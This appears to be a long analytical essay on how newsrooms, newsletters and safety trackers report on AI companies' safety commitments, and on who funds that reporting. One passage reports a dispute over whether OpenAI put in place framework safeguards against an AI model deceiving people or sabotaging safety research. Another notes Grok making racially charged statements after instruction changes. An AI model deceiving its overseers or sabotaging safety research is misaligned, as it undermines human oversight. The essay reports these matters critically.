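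This evidence also has little effect on the final grade. The indicator is one of four in the governance domain, which is one of six domains, so it would make up about 4% of a company's overall grade if the reviewers weighted the four equally.

For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the institute found no public or media record of whistleblowing or retaliation. That could mean that nothing happened or that no reporter looked. The instructions to reviewers list few leaks and no credible retaliation cases among the signs of good practice, so a company could get a better grade because reporters ignored it. The lack of coverage doesn't seem to have misled the reviewers, who gave all three companies an F for governance.

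Under the instructions, evidence from the past 24 months should also count twice as much as older evidence, to reward companies that reform. Vox published its articles on OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, so they passed the 24-month mark about two weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The rule is fair to a company that has changed, but a scandal loses weight with age even if nobody has checked whether the company reformed.

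Trackers also borrow from one another. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates the same documents, and used some of SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. Agreement between the two projects about a framework is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

### What newsrooms take from trackers

In June 2025 The Midas Project and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a long compilation of concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. In Fortune's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, Nolan (2025) reported that the compilation drew on legal complaints, open letters, social media and press reports, and that news outlets had already published much of it. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

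Newsrooms and trackers can end up repeating each other's claims this way. A magazine prints a remark about Altman, the watchdogs include it in their compilation, and Fortune covers the compilation and prints the remark again. Someone who has seen the remark three times still has only one piece of evidence. The compilation was still useful because few people would have noticed a pattern in articles published years apart.

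In February 2026, the Midas Project went to Fortune with a new allegation that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law, SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Altman had said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards for such models against misbehaviour by the AI itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a failure to do so could cost OpenAI millions of dollars in fines.

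OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model with High cyber capability can also work independently for long periods, and its tests indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

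OpenAI's defence would be more convincing if the company had published this reading before it had a model that depended on it. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. The Midas Project, however, was working from published documents and could not see OpenAI's internal safeguards.

OpenAI could easily have prevented further arguments of this kind by revising its framework. SB 53 allows a developer to do so if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June, nearly four months after Fortune's article, OpenAI's latest framework was still the April 2025 version.

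The allegation against OpenAI is unproven, but the lack of a public ruling does not clear the company, because California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The newsroom's contribution was to get answers from OpenAI and the state. Fortune also revised the article on the day it appeared, moving OpenAI's denial higher and changing the headline to say that the company disputed the claim. That made the article fairer, since people who read only the headline would now know about the dispute.

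When Axios covered the 2026 Index, it similarly told readers that the institute was an advocate with strong views, and it printed an objection from Mistral, which had received the lowest score. Mistral releases its models' weights, and argued that the grading penalises this even though open weights let customers add the safety controls they need. This is a reasonable complaint about some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, despite promising in Seoul to publish one.

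### What each can see

The people who run trackers mostly read what companies publish, and they often read it more carefully than reporters do. Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. In the online discussion that followed, one reader thought he should give OpenAI credit for committing 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the commitment covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which the reader had overlooked. Another reader mentioned Politico's report that companies had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute early access to their models. Stein-Perlman suspected that Politico was wrong to say the companies had promised this access. If so, the lack of access was concerning but broke no commitment.

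He could not determine from careful reading how much compute the team was getting. Fortune's sources, who knew the team's work, said it was getting too little. One participant had heard OpenAI employees complain that it had too much, but this was a secondhand impression of what people outside the team felt. A tracker that accepts only public documents as evidence has to leave the question open.

A scorecard can gather evidence by putting the same questions to every company in the same month, which newspapers rarely try to do. The companies' answers can provide information without anyone having to leak it. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but Google described its policy in the survey. On that basis, the institute gave Google 10 out of 10 for protecting employees who responsibly go to the media when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. OpenAI received 5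 and Anthropic 0. Z.ai disclosed that its safety team had at least ten technical staff.

But the companies chose what to disclose. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also left out some important practices, such as spending on security for model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. A reporter can ask Google's employees whether anyone has ever used the protection for talking to the media and whether they would trust it.

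Vague promises are a problem for both newsrooms and trackers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies and finds their commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether the companies have kept them. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score only 54%, which is still three times the median. Even when an insider reveals what a company did, readers can't tell whether it broke a promise that could mean several things.

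### Coverage, and promises kept

Newsrooms have concentrated on a few companies. Five of the nine best-documented disputes between 2024 and 2026 concern OpenAI, which has many former employees willing to talk. Three concern Anthropic and one concerns Google.

Trackers cover more companies, but they don't all cover the same ones. METR counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025, and seven of those are not in the Index. The Index covers nine companies, including four that have no such framework. The institute chose the nine mainly for the strength of their models and their continued investment, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one.

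| Company | Framework in METR's December 2025 count | Overall grade in the 2026 Index | Press citations under reporting culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | 0 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 5 |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | 2 |
| Z.ai | No | D- | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | 2 |
| xAI | Yes | F | 1 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0 |
| Mistral | No | F | 0 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | Yes | Not graded | Not covered |

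The last column understates the press's interest in OpenAI, because the institute summarised older OpenAI episodes, including the exit agreements, without citing the articles again. The bottom row is more worrying, because if G42 in Abu Dhabi or Naver in South Korea quietly dropped a safety promise, the Index would not grade the change and few Western reporters would be looking for it, though METR's list might help somebody notice the new document.

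Trackers are much better than newspapers at recording promises that companies keep. A newspaper has little reason to report that a company did what it said it would, while a tracker records the outcome either way. Anthropic, for example, has published the standing instructions for its Claude apps since August 2024 and committed to logging changes. The institute listed the instructions for thirteen models and counted the updates to each. It also recorded the blogger Simon Willison's finding that the published instructions omit the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

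xAI's record on a similar promise is less clear. In 2025 The Guardian and TechCrunch reported on unauthorised changes to the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, one of which led it to make racially charged statements. The company responded by publishing the instructions and promising to update them regularly. When the institute checked for the 2026 edition, the latest update was from December 2025. Six months without an update could mean that xAI had broken its word or that it had changed nothing, and outsiders can't tell which. Still, somebody went back to look, a year after the promise had stopped being news.

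A list of kept promises also protects readers who might otherwise conclude, from investigations alone, that AI companies break every commitment they make. But a reader who saw only METR's list might think that twelve companies had done what was necessary.

### Reach

Audiences are hard to compare because the available figures measure different things. An archive of Stein-Perlman's newsletter from June 2025, when he had been writing it for a year, shows no post with more than six likes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers vote on posts, his post launching the site had 128 points, but his post on the Seoul commitments, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, had only 12. In the Seoul post, he complained that people paid "almost no attention" to the contents of safety frameworks or whether companies followed them.

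Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, does somewhat better. Of its twelve most recent posts in early October 2026, eleven had between 6 and 26 likes. The other, which argued with a critic of the AI industry about OpenAI's finances, had 131. Most readers never like a post, so the numbers are useful only for comparing posts in the same newsletter. They suggest that an argument about money can attract far more interest than one about safety.

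Large newspapers have more readers than dedicated trackers, but some charge for access. People who don't subscribe to the Financial Times learned about OpenAI's shortened tests from free summaries, which did not always distinguish a hurried test from a skipped one. METR's list and the Index are free, and AI Lab Watch's newsletter published only free issues.

A citation is better evidence that someone with power has read a report than a subscriber count is. For instance, the footnotes in the five senators' letter to OpenAI show that their staff used press reports to write the questions, but not that those reports changed the company's conduct.

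A project can also be useful even if few people read it. The Future of Life Institute used AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research in the 2026 Index, and extended it to newer research and more companies. The site had struggled for attention, but its record gave evidence to a panel that included Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the Index's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and pointed out that more than half of them had answered, compared with little or no interest at first. The replies show that some companies would rather answer than be marked as silent. But Tegmark was promoting his own project, he did not name a practice that any company had changed, and xAI had just stopped answering.

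### What lasts

AI Lab Watch was an ambitious project for one person without funding. After the launch, Stein-Perlman added a page on companies' commitments in May 2024 and another on their integrity that July, then a second website on their risk assessments in May 2025. He had planned to keep the site up to date and hoped to find an institution to house it. In September 2025, about sixteen months after the launch, he posted a notice on the home page that he was no longer maintaining the site but might return to it or hand it to somebody else. He gave no reason in the notice.

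The notice matters because an abandoned tracker can be worse than none. A scorecard looks the same after its author stops work, so readers have no reason to suspect that the percentages are old. Other sites may not pass on the notice. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, an entry in a newsletter directory, still listed the newsletter as active and weekly nine months after its last issue, although it had published only twenty issues in two years.

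METR's list, *Published company policies*, has fared better. METR first posted it on 8 February 2025 as a list of links, and it is now closer to an archive. It has nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from the September 2023 original to version 3.4. A reader can compare the October 2024 and March 2025 versions and look for the deleted promise about ASL-4 without relying on Anthropic's website. METR has staff and other reasons to follow these policies, so the list doesn't depend on one person's enthusiasm.

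Relying on an old copy of a graded tracker is riskier. The Midas Project launched its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025 and planned to update the grades as companies changed their policies. But its press release from that month, which names Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that fell short, is still online at other sites. xAI has since replaced its draft framework, and Meta published a longer one in April 2026. The finding about Mistral was still correct in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Anyone who quotes a grade from the release should therefore give its date.

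Even a scorecard with regular editions is slightly out of date when it appears. Reviewers for the 2026 Index had version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, dated 29 April. METR dates version 3.3 to May, before evidence collection for the Index ended, and Anthropic issued version 3.4 in July, the month the Index came out. The revisions may not have affected the grade, but METR is the better source for what Anthropic currently promises.

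Newsrooms usually last longer than small trackers, but they don't promise to keep following a subject. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story of OpenAI's exit agreements, left Vox in 2025 for a new magazine, The Argument. Vox still has her articles, but the former employees who trusted her with their contracts have no particular reason to trust her replacement.

A newsletter can stop publishing for months even if its writer hasn't left. Lovely published nothing in Obsolete between 15 December 2025 and 9 April 2026. He had a book coming out, and five of the twelve posts from the past year direct readers to the book or to articles he wrote for other publications. Lovely had caught Anthropic withdrawing its ASL-4 promise in 2025, but Obsolete had no post when the company made a much larger change during the gap and dropped its pledge to pause. TIME and others covered that change, so the public missed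 little, but those outlets might not have noticed a smaller deletion.

News organisations also generally write a new article when something changes, and the old one stays unchanged in search results beside it. Nolan's article on "The OpenAI Files" says that OpenAI "is currently completely controlled by its nonprofit board", which was a fair description in June 2025. That October, Lovely reported that key regulators had agreed to let the company restructure as a for-profit and end its limits on investors' profits. In November 2026, Nolan's article on SB 53 still had only the update from the day it was published.

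Somebody then has to connect the first report with the follow-up. The BBC reported that a Google sales employee in London had accused the company of retaliating against her for reporting a manager, and later that a judge had dismissed all her claims. A person who found only the first article would think worse of Google than the evidence justifies. The Index puts both in the same entry, under Google's reporting culture.

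Links also decay. In 2021 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain and two colleagues published a study of more than two million outside links in New York Times articles. A quarter of the links to specific pages no longer worked. In a sample of working links, 13% led to pages that had changed significantly since the newspaper linked to them. Changed pages are an especially serious problem for reporting on company policies, because companies often publish a new policy at the old address. A reader who follows a link from a 2024 article about OpenAI's usage policies may find the current rules and conclude that the reporter misquoted them. Reporters can prevent this by linking to an archived copy or, as The Decoder did, publishing screenshots.

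### What newsletters add

Newsletter writers do some of the work of both newsrooms and trackers. They can call a company for comment, as a reporter would, and they can return to the same document every few months because their readers are mainly interested in the subject.

Some dedicated trackers break news. Transformer reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing safety report more than a week before Fortune did, because Shakeel Hashim had checked whether Google released one with the model. Fortune then brought the story to a larger audience and got more answers from Google.

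Zvi Mowshowitz mainly assembles and interprets what others have found. He publishes several long posts a week, and his numbered series on OpenAI had reached its sixteenth part when he wrote about The New Yorker's investigation of Altman. He quoted the article at length, compared it with what earlier reports had established, and said where he thought it was unfair. A newspaper would seldom give so much space to another publication's story. His readers could see which claims were new, and those without a subscription to the magazine could read important passages, such as the one on the Superalignment team's share of compute.

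Following one company for years also makes it easier to notice when its explanations change. Lovely keeps a separate section of Obsolete for OpenAI's restructuring, so readers can trace the company's plans over several posts. His comparison of Anthropic's 2023 and 2025 policies also depended on knowing what the company had said before. A general reporter who first read the policy on the day Claude Opus 4 came out would have had no reason to look for a promise that was no longer there.

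The weaknesses come from having so few people involved. A newsletter writer may have no editor or fact-checker, so mistakes are more likely to reach readers. Lovely had to add a redline to his article on Anthropic after publication, which an editor might have found beforehand. To his credit, he added it openly.

Newsletter writers partly make up for this by reading each other. When Stein-Perlman criticised xAI's new safety framework in September 2025, he noted that Mowshowitz agreed with him and that he had heard no disagreement, according to Reletter's copy of the post. Mowshowitz's agreement is some evidence for the criticism, since he is a careful reader and could check the framework himself. But both men worry about catastrophic risk from AI and write for people who share that worry, so they might overlook the same counterargument. xAI, which was best placed to supply one, had not replied.

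## Who pays for the reporting

Hardly anyone pays a reporter specifically to check whether AI companies have kept their promises. Newsrooms fund this work from subscriptions, advertising, donations and, increasingly, fees from AI companies. Any of these could affect which stories reporters pursue and how aggressively they investigate them. The payments are fairly easy to identify, but their effect on a particular story is much harder to show.

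### Licensing deals and lawsuits

On 29 May 2024, a week after Piper's second article about OpenAI's exit agreements, OpenAI and Vox's owner, Vox Media, announced a partnership. According to OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), ChatGPT would draw on Vox Media's publications, credit them and send readers to their sites. OpenAI could use the archives to improve its technology, and Vox Media would use OpenAI's tools in its advertising business. Brad Lightcap, who had signed the exit agreement for OpenAI, welcomed the deal in a statement.

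The Atlantic and Vox Media made separate deals with OpenAI at the same time. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reported that both agreements would last several years and let OpenAI train its models on the publishers' archives.

The date probably counts in the newsroom's favour, even though it looks bad for Vox. Two companies could hardly have agreed on such a contract in the twelve days after Piper's first article, so they were probably already negotiating while she was gathering documents. Vox therefore published its most damaging reports on OpenAI when they could have jeopardised its owner's deal. Piper and her editors may not have known about the talks, in which case the business side had kept that information from the newsroom, as it should.

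Unions representing writers at both publishers issued statements of concern, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Content Deals Leave News Writers Alarmed*. Vox's editorial director, Bryan Walsh, warned in "This article is OpenAI training data" that AI products could cause a sharp drop in search traffic. Vox disclosed the agreement in its later coverage, and in April 2026 The Verge, another Vox Media site, published a long interview with Farrow about Altman's honesty.

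Several other publishers that have investigated OpenAI license content to it. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, was reportedly due to receive $250 million over five years, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI partners with The Atlantic and The Verge publisher Vox Media* (2024). The Financial Times and Condé Nast, which publishes The New Yorker, also have deals.

Other publishers went to court, including The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The news sites The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI the following February, as Fortune's *Digital news outlets file lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024) reported.

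| Outlet | Tie to OpenAI | Reporting after the tie began |
|---|---|---|
| The Verge | Vox Media licenses its content | Interview with Farrow about Altman |
| The Atlantic | Licenses its content | Hao's 2025 article on Sutskever and Altman |
| Financial Times | Licenses its content | Shortened safety tests |
| The Wall Street Journal | News Corp licenses its content | Decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra |
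| The New Yorker | Condé Nast licenses its content | Investigation of Altman |
| The New York Times | Is suing | Kokotajlo's account of leaving OpenAI |

The publishers with licensing deals evidently kept investigating OpenAI. But the table can't include stories that editors dropped or reporters never proposed. A publisher with a fixed fee for several years may also feel fairly free until it negotiates a renewal, which for News Corp would be around 2029.

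A publisher that is suing OpenAI has the opposite incentive, since it might want the public to think badly of the company. The Intercept published its article on military uses nearly seven weeks before it sued, but its lawyers may already have been preparing the case. Any bias matters little for the article's main finding, because readers could compare the two versions of OpenAI's policy themselves.

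### Access, relationships and ownership

Companies can also reward reporters with access. In a memo published in August 2026, TIME's editors promoted a cover story that drew on "unprecedented access" inside OpenAI (TIME, 2026). They also planned to publish their AI newsletter five days a week and hold more events for AI leaders. Such events need well-known executives, who can decline to attend if they dislike the magazine's reporting.

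A magazine that relies on a company for access is less likely to hear about decisions the company would like to keep quiet. Anthropic's officials chose to talk to TIME's reporter about a decision they were about to defend in public. Access doesn't always soften coverage, though, and TIME's headline about Anthropic's pledge to pause was blunt.

Some journalists have personal ties to the companies they cover. Casey Newton, who hosts the podcast *Machine Gods* with Kevin Roose, discloses on air that his fiancé works for Anthropic, as he did in an episode that NPR (2026) broadcast in November. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* is stricter and bars reporters from directly covering an AI company that employs their spouse. A show with two hosts could hardly adopt this rule, because one host would have to sit out every discussion of Anthropic. Disclosure at least lets listeners take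 the relationship into account.

AI companies also hire people who write about them. The newsletter Artificial Ignorance stopped publishing news round-ups when its writer took a job at OpenAI. *On Joining OpenAI* explains that commentary can slide into "amplification". Ending the round-ups was responsible, but it left one fewer outsider following the news.

In April 2026 OpenAI went further and bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show. The price was reportedly in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026). The Decoder suggested that OpenAI wanted to steer public opinion and called the purchase "lobbying dressed up as journalism". TBPN covered technology in the loose style of a sports programme, so the sale probably didn't remove much scrutiny, but it does show that an AI company will pay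 a large sum for a friendly place to talk.

### Donors who worry about AI

In his article on Anthropic's ASL-4 promise, Lovely disclosed that the Omidyar Network had supported him as a "Reporter in Residence". Obsolete also disclosed that the network had invested in Anthropic. Lovely accused Anthropic of backpedalling, so the funding didn't lead to a favourable story. The disclosure is just as useful to readers of his articles about OpenAI, because an investor in Anthropic might be happier with those.

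Vox has disclosed that the foundation of an early investor in Anthropic helps fund Future Perfect, the section Piper wrote for.

Most of the public argument about donors concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that started in 2022 and pays reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms. Its 2026 fellowship offers nine-month placements with stipends of $60,000 to $80,000, and up to $110,000 for experienced people, according to *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*. The Guardian, Bloomberg, TIME and NBC News all hosted fellows the year before.

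By early November 2026 Tarbell had received about $26 million, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving gave 89% of this. The foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has ties to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's true share is probably slightly lower, because Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists several donors missing from the database.

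Tarbell also publishes the newsletter Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving and takes no advertising. Transformer tells readers that its coverage is based on the view that transformative AI systems may be close and could be dangerous. It says its funders don't choose its stories or see them in advance, and it promises to disclose their funding whenever it reports on them.

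In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. Tarbell was paying the reporter, and one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC, which then added a disclosure. OpenAI was right that readers should have known who was paying for the reporting. But it did not object to the reporting itself, and NBC did not withdraw the story.

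The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made the broader accusation that donors sceptical of AI were paying to insert reporters into newsrooms to amplify their concerns. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. The fellows also wrote about deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use, which the Examiner counted as worried coverage too. Any reporter covering AI would write about these topics. The review would be more convincing if it had compared the fellows with colleagues in the same newsrooms who were paid by the publisher.

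In The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, Jordan Schachtel objected to a separate programme of grants for individual articles. He calculated that Tarbell paid more than $7,600 per article on average and suggested that this helped explain why so much of the press treats AI "like a horror film". The grants are too small to explain that. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Tarbell had given about $400,000 in its smaller grants over four years. At Schachtel's rate, that would pay for about fifty articles.

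Amuse on X's *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It* is just as partisan but makes a better argument, which is that a donor who chooses the right writers never has to tell them what to write. The general point is sound, because a firewall between donors and editors doesn't affect how the reporters are chosen. The newsletter's writer had applied for a Tarbell grant and said that a rejection would show the centre was buying a viewpoint, but one rejection couldn't show that, because an applicant might be turned down for other reasons.

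Tarbell's early recruiting somewhat supports this argument. *Tarbell Fellowship 2024 applications open*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended journalism to people "interested in reducing risks from advanced AI" and said journalists could build interest in particular policy proposals. In an appeal for donations on Manifund, Tarbell listed journalists' scepticism about transformative AI among the problems with current coverage. Organisations adapt such texts to their readers, but someone who thought the risks were exaggerated would have been less likely to apply.

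Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied to Tani that fellows and their host newsrooms have "total autonomy" and that Tarbell never directs coverage. Tarbell says on its website that it selects fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, not their ideology. Naina Bajekal, a spokesperson for Coefficient Giving and former executive editor of TIME, said the foundation was not involved in coverage decisions.

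People who have worked with Tarbell mostly agree. In *Introducing Dan Kagan-Kans*, the newsletter Understanding AI tells readers that the donors funding its new writer's fellowship believe AI poses an existential risk, and that Tarbell has never tried to influence the newsletter's coverage. Marius Hobbhahn, whom several fellows had interviewed, praised their accuracy and said their questions were often critical. His praise is specific, but he wrote it to recommend a $10,000 donation to Tarbell. Ideally, reporters should not owe even a small part of their salary to someone they interview.

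Tani found that fellows had produced scoops, some of them positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still thought editors might want to hesitate before accepting reporters whose pay comes from an organisation with a point of view. Semafor, his employer, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani's caution seems fair. Nobody has identified a story that a donor ordered or stopped, but the donors' interests probably affect who gets paid to cover AI and what they find worth investigating.

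Newsrooms may soon depend more on this money. Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that Tarbell would give at least $10 million to newsrooms and media ventures by the end of 2027, starting with $250,000 for an NPR reporting team and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*. The recipients keep editorial control. A large newsroom can lose one fellow without much trouble, but a new show might not survive losing such a grant, and its hosts will know that when they discuss Tarbell's donors.

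### What subscribers and advertisers reward

A newsroom that relies on subscriptions has to offer something people can't read free elsewhere, and an exclusive does this much better than a routine check. Tarbell argued in its Manifund appeal that even technology desks tend to favour model releases and funding deals over slower developments, though it had an interest in saying so because it was asking for money to fill the gap.

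Commercial pressure also weakens the claim that donors explain the press's negative coverage of AI. The Washington Examiner itself cited studies showing that negative headlines attract far more readers, so newspapers would have published plenty of worrying stories about AI without funding from Coefficient Giving.

Subscription income can make a newsletter less dependent on donors. When Kai Williams, another Understanding AI writer, finished his fellowship in 2026, the newsletter began paying him from subscriptions, as it announced in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*. But a small newsletter that relies on subscribers may find it hard to publish something they don't want to hear. People who pay to read about reckless AI companies might not renew if the writer keeps finding that the companies behaved well.

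Advertising creates similar pressure to attract attention, and sometimes a more direct conflict of interest. Tani pointed out that independent writers and podcasters often sell their own advertisements while covering the companies in their field. Hosts can charge more for advertisements they read aloud because listeners trust them, and their reporting depends on the same trust.

Newsrooms that are short of money find outside help harder to refuse. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on its Tarbell fellow. It kept coverage that cost it little, though this doesn't mean that it replaced its own staff with a reporter someone else was paying for. Other outlets were expanding. TIME announced in its memo that it had hired Naomi Nix, who had covered Meta for The Washington Post, and Manisha Ganguly, an investigative reporter at The Guardian.

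### The trackers' own interests

Dedicated trackers also have donors, and some promote policies. The Future of Life Institute wants governments to restrain AI development, and poor grades in its AI Safety Index support that case. OpenAI had also allegedly tried to silence the institute and other critics by legal means, and the institute continued to grade the company.

The grades show little sign of a grudge against OpenAI. Only Anthropic scored higher in the 2026 edition, and outside reviewers set the grades, although the institute chose the indicators and the evidence they saw. The institute's wish for stricter rules is more likely to have lowered the whole industry's grades than one company's.

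The institute gave Tarbell $150,000 and uses news articles as evidence in the Index. It could therefore help pay a reporter and then lower a company's grade based on that reporter's article. The gift is less than 1% of what Tarbell has received, and even Tarbell's critics haven't identified a case of this happening. But because of this connection, the Index and a Tarbell fellow's article may not be independent of each other.

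A larger problem is that many of these projects rely on one foundation, Coefficient Giving. It supports Tarbell and Transformer, has funded the Future of Life Institute, and gave $1 million to The Argument, the magazine Piper joined, for journalism on economic growth and related policies. If the foundation lost interest in AI, much of this work would shrink at the same time.

### What a reader can check

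A reader can look for a disclosure at the end of the article, then check the author's biography and the publication's page about its funding. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000, and it asks newsrooms to disclose its support. The publisher or the AI company usually announces a licensing deal. These checks take a few minutes, but NBC's readers could have missed the connection to the Future of Life Institute if they didn't know to look up Tarbell's donors.

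A publication's funding matters less when readers can check the evidence themselves. Piper's findings about the exit agreements would be just as strong if OpenAI had been paying Vox at the time, because anyone can read the contracts. Readers of Fortune's article on the missing compute had to trust the reporter's judgment of anonymous sources, so any financial interest would matter more there.

Readers can also compare what publications with conflicting interests report. The Wall Street Journal's owner earns licensing fees from OpenAI, while The New York Times is suing the company. If reporters at both newspapers confirm a claim about OpenAI from their own sources, neither the fees nor the lawsuit explains the claim well.
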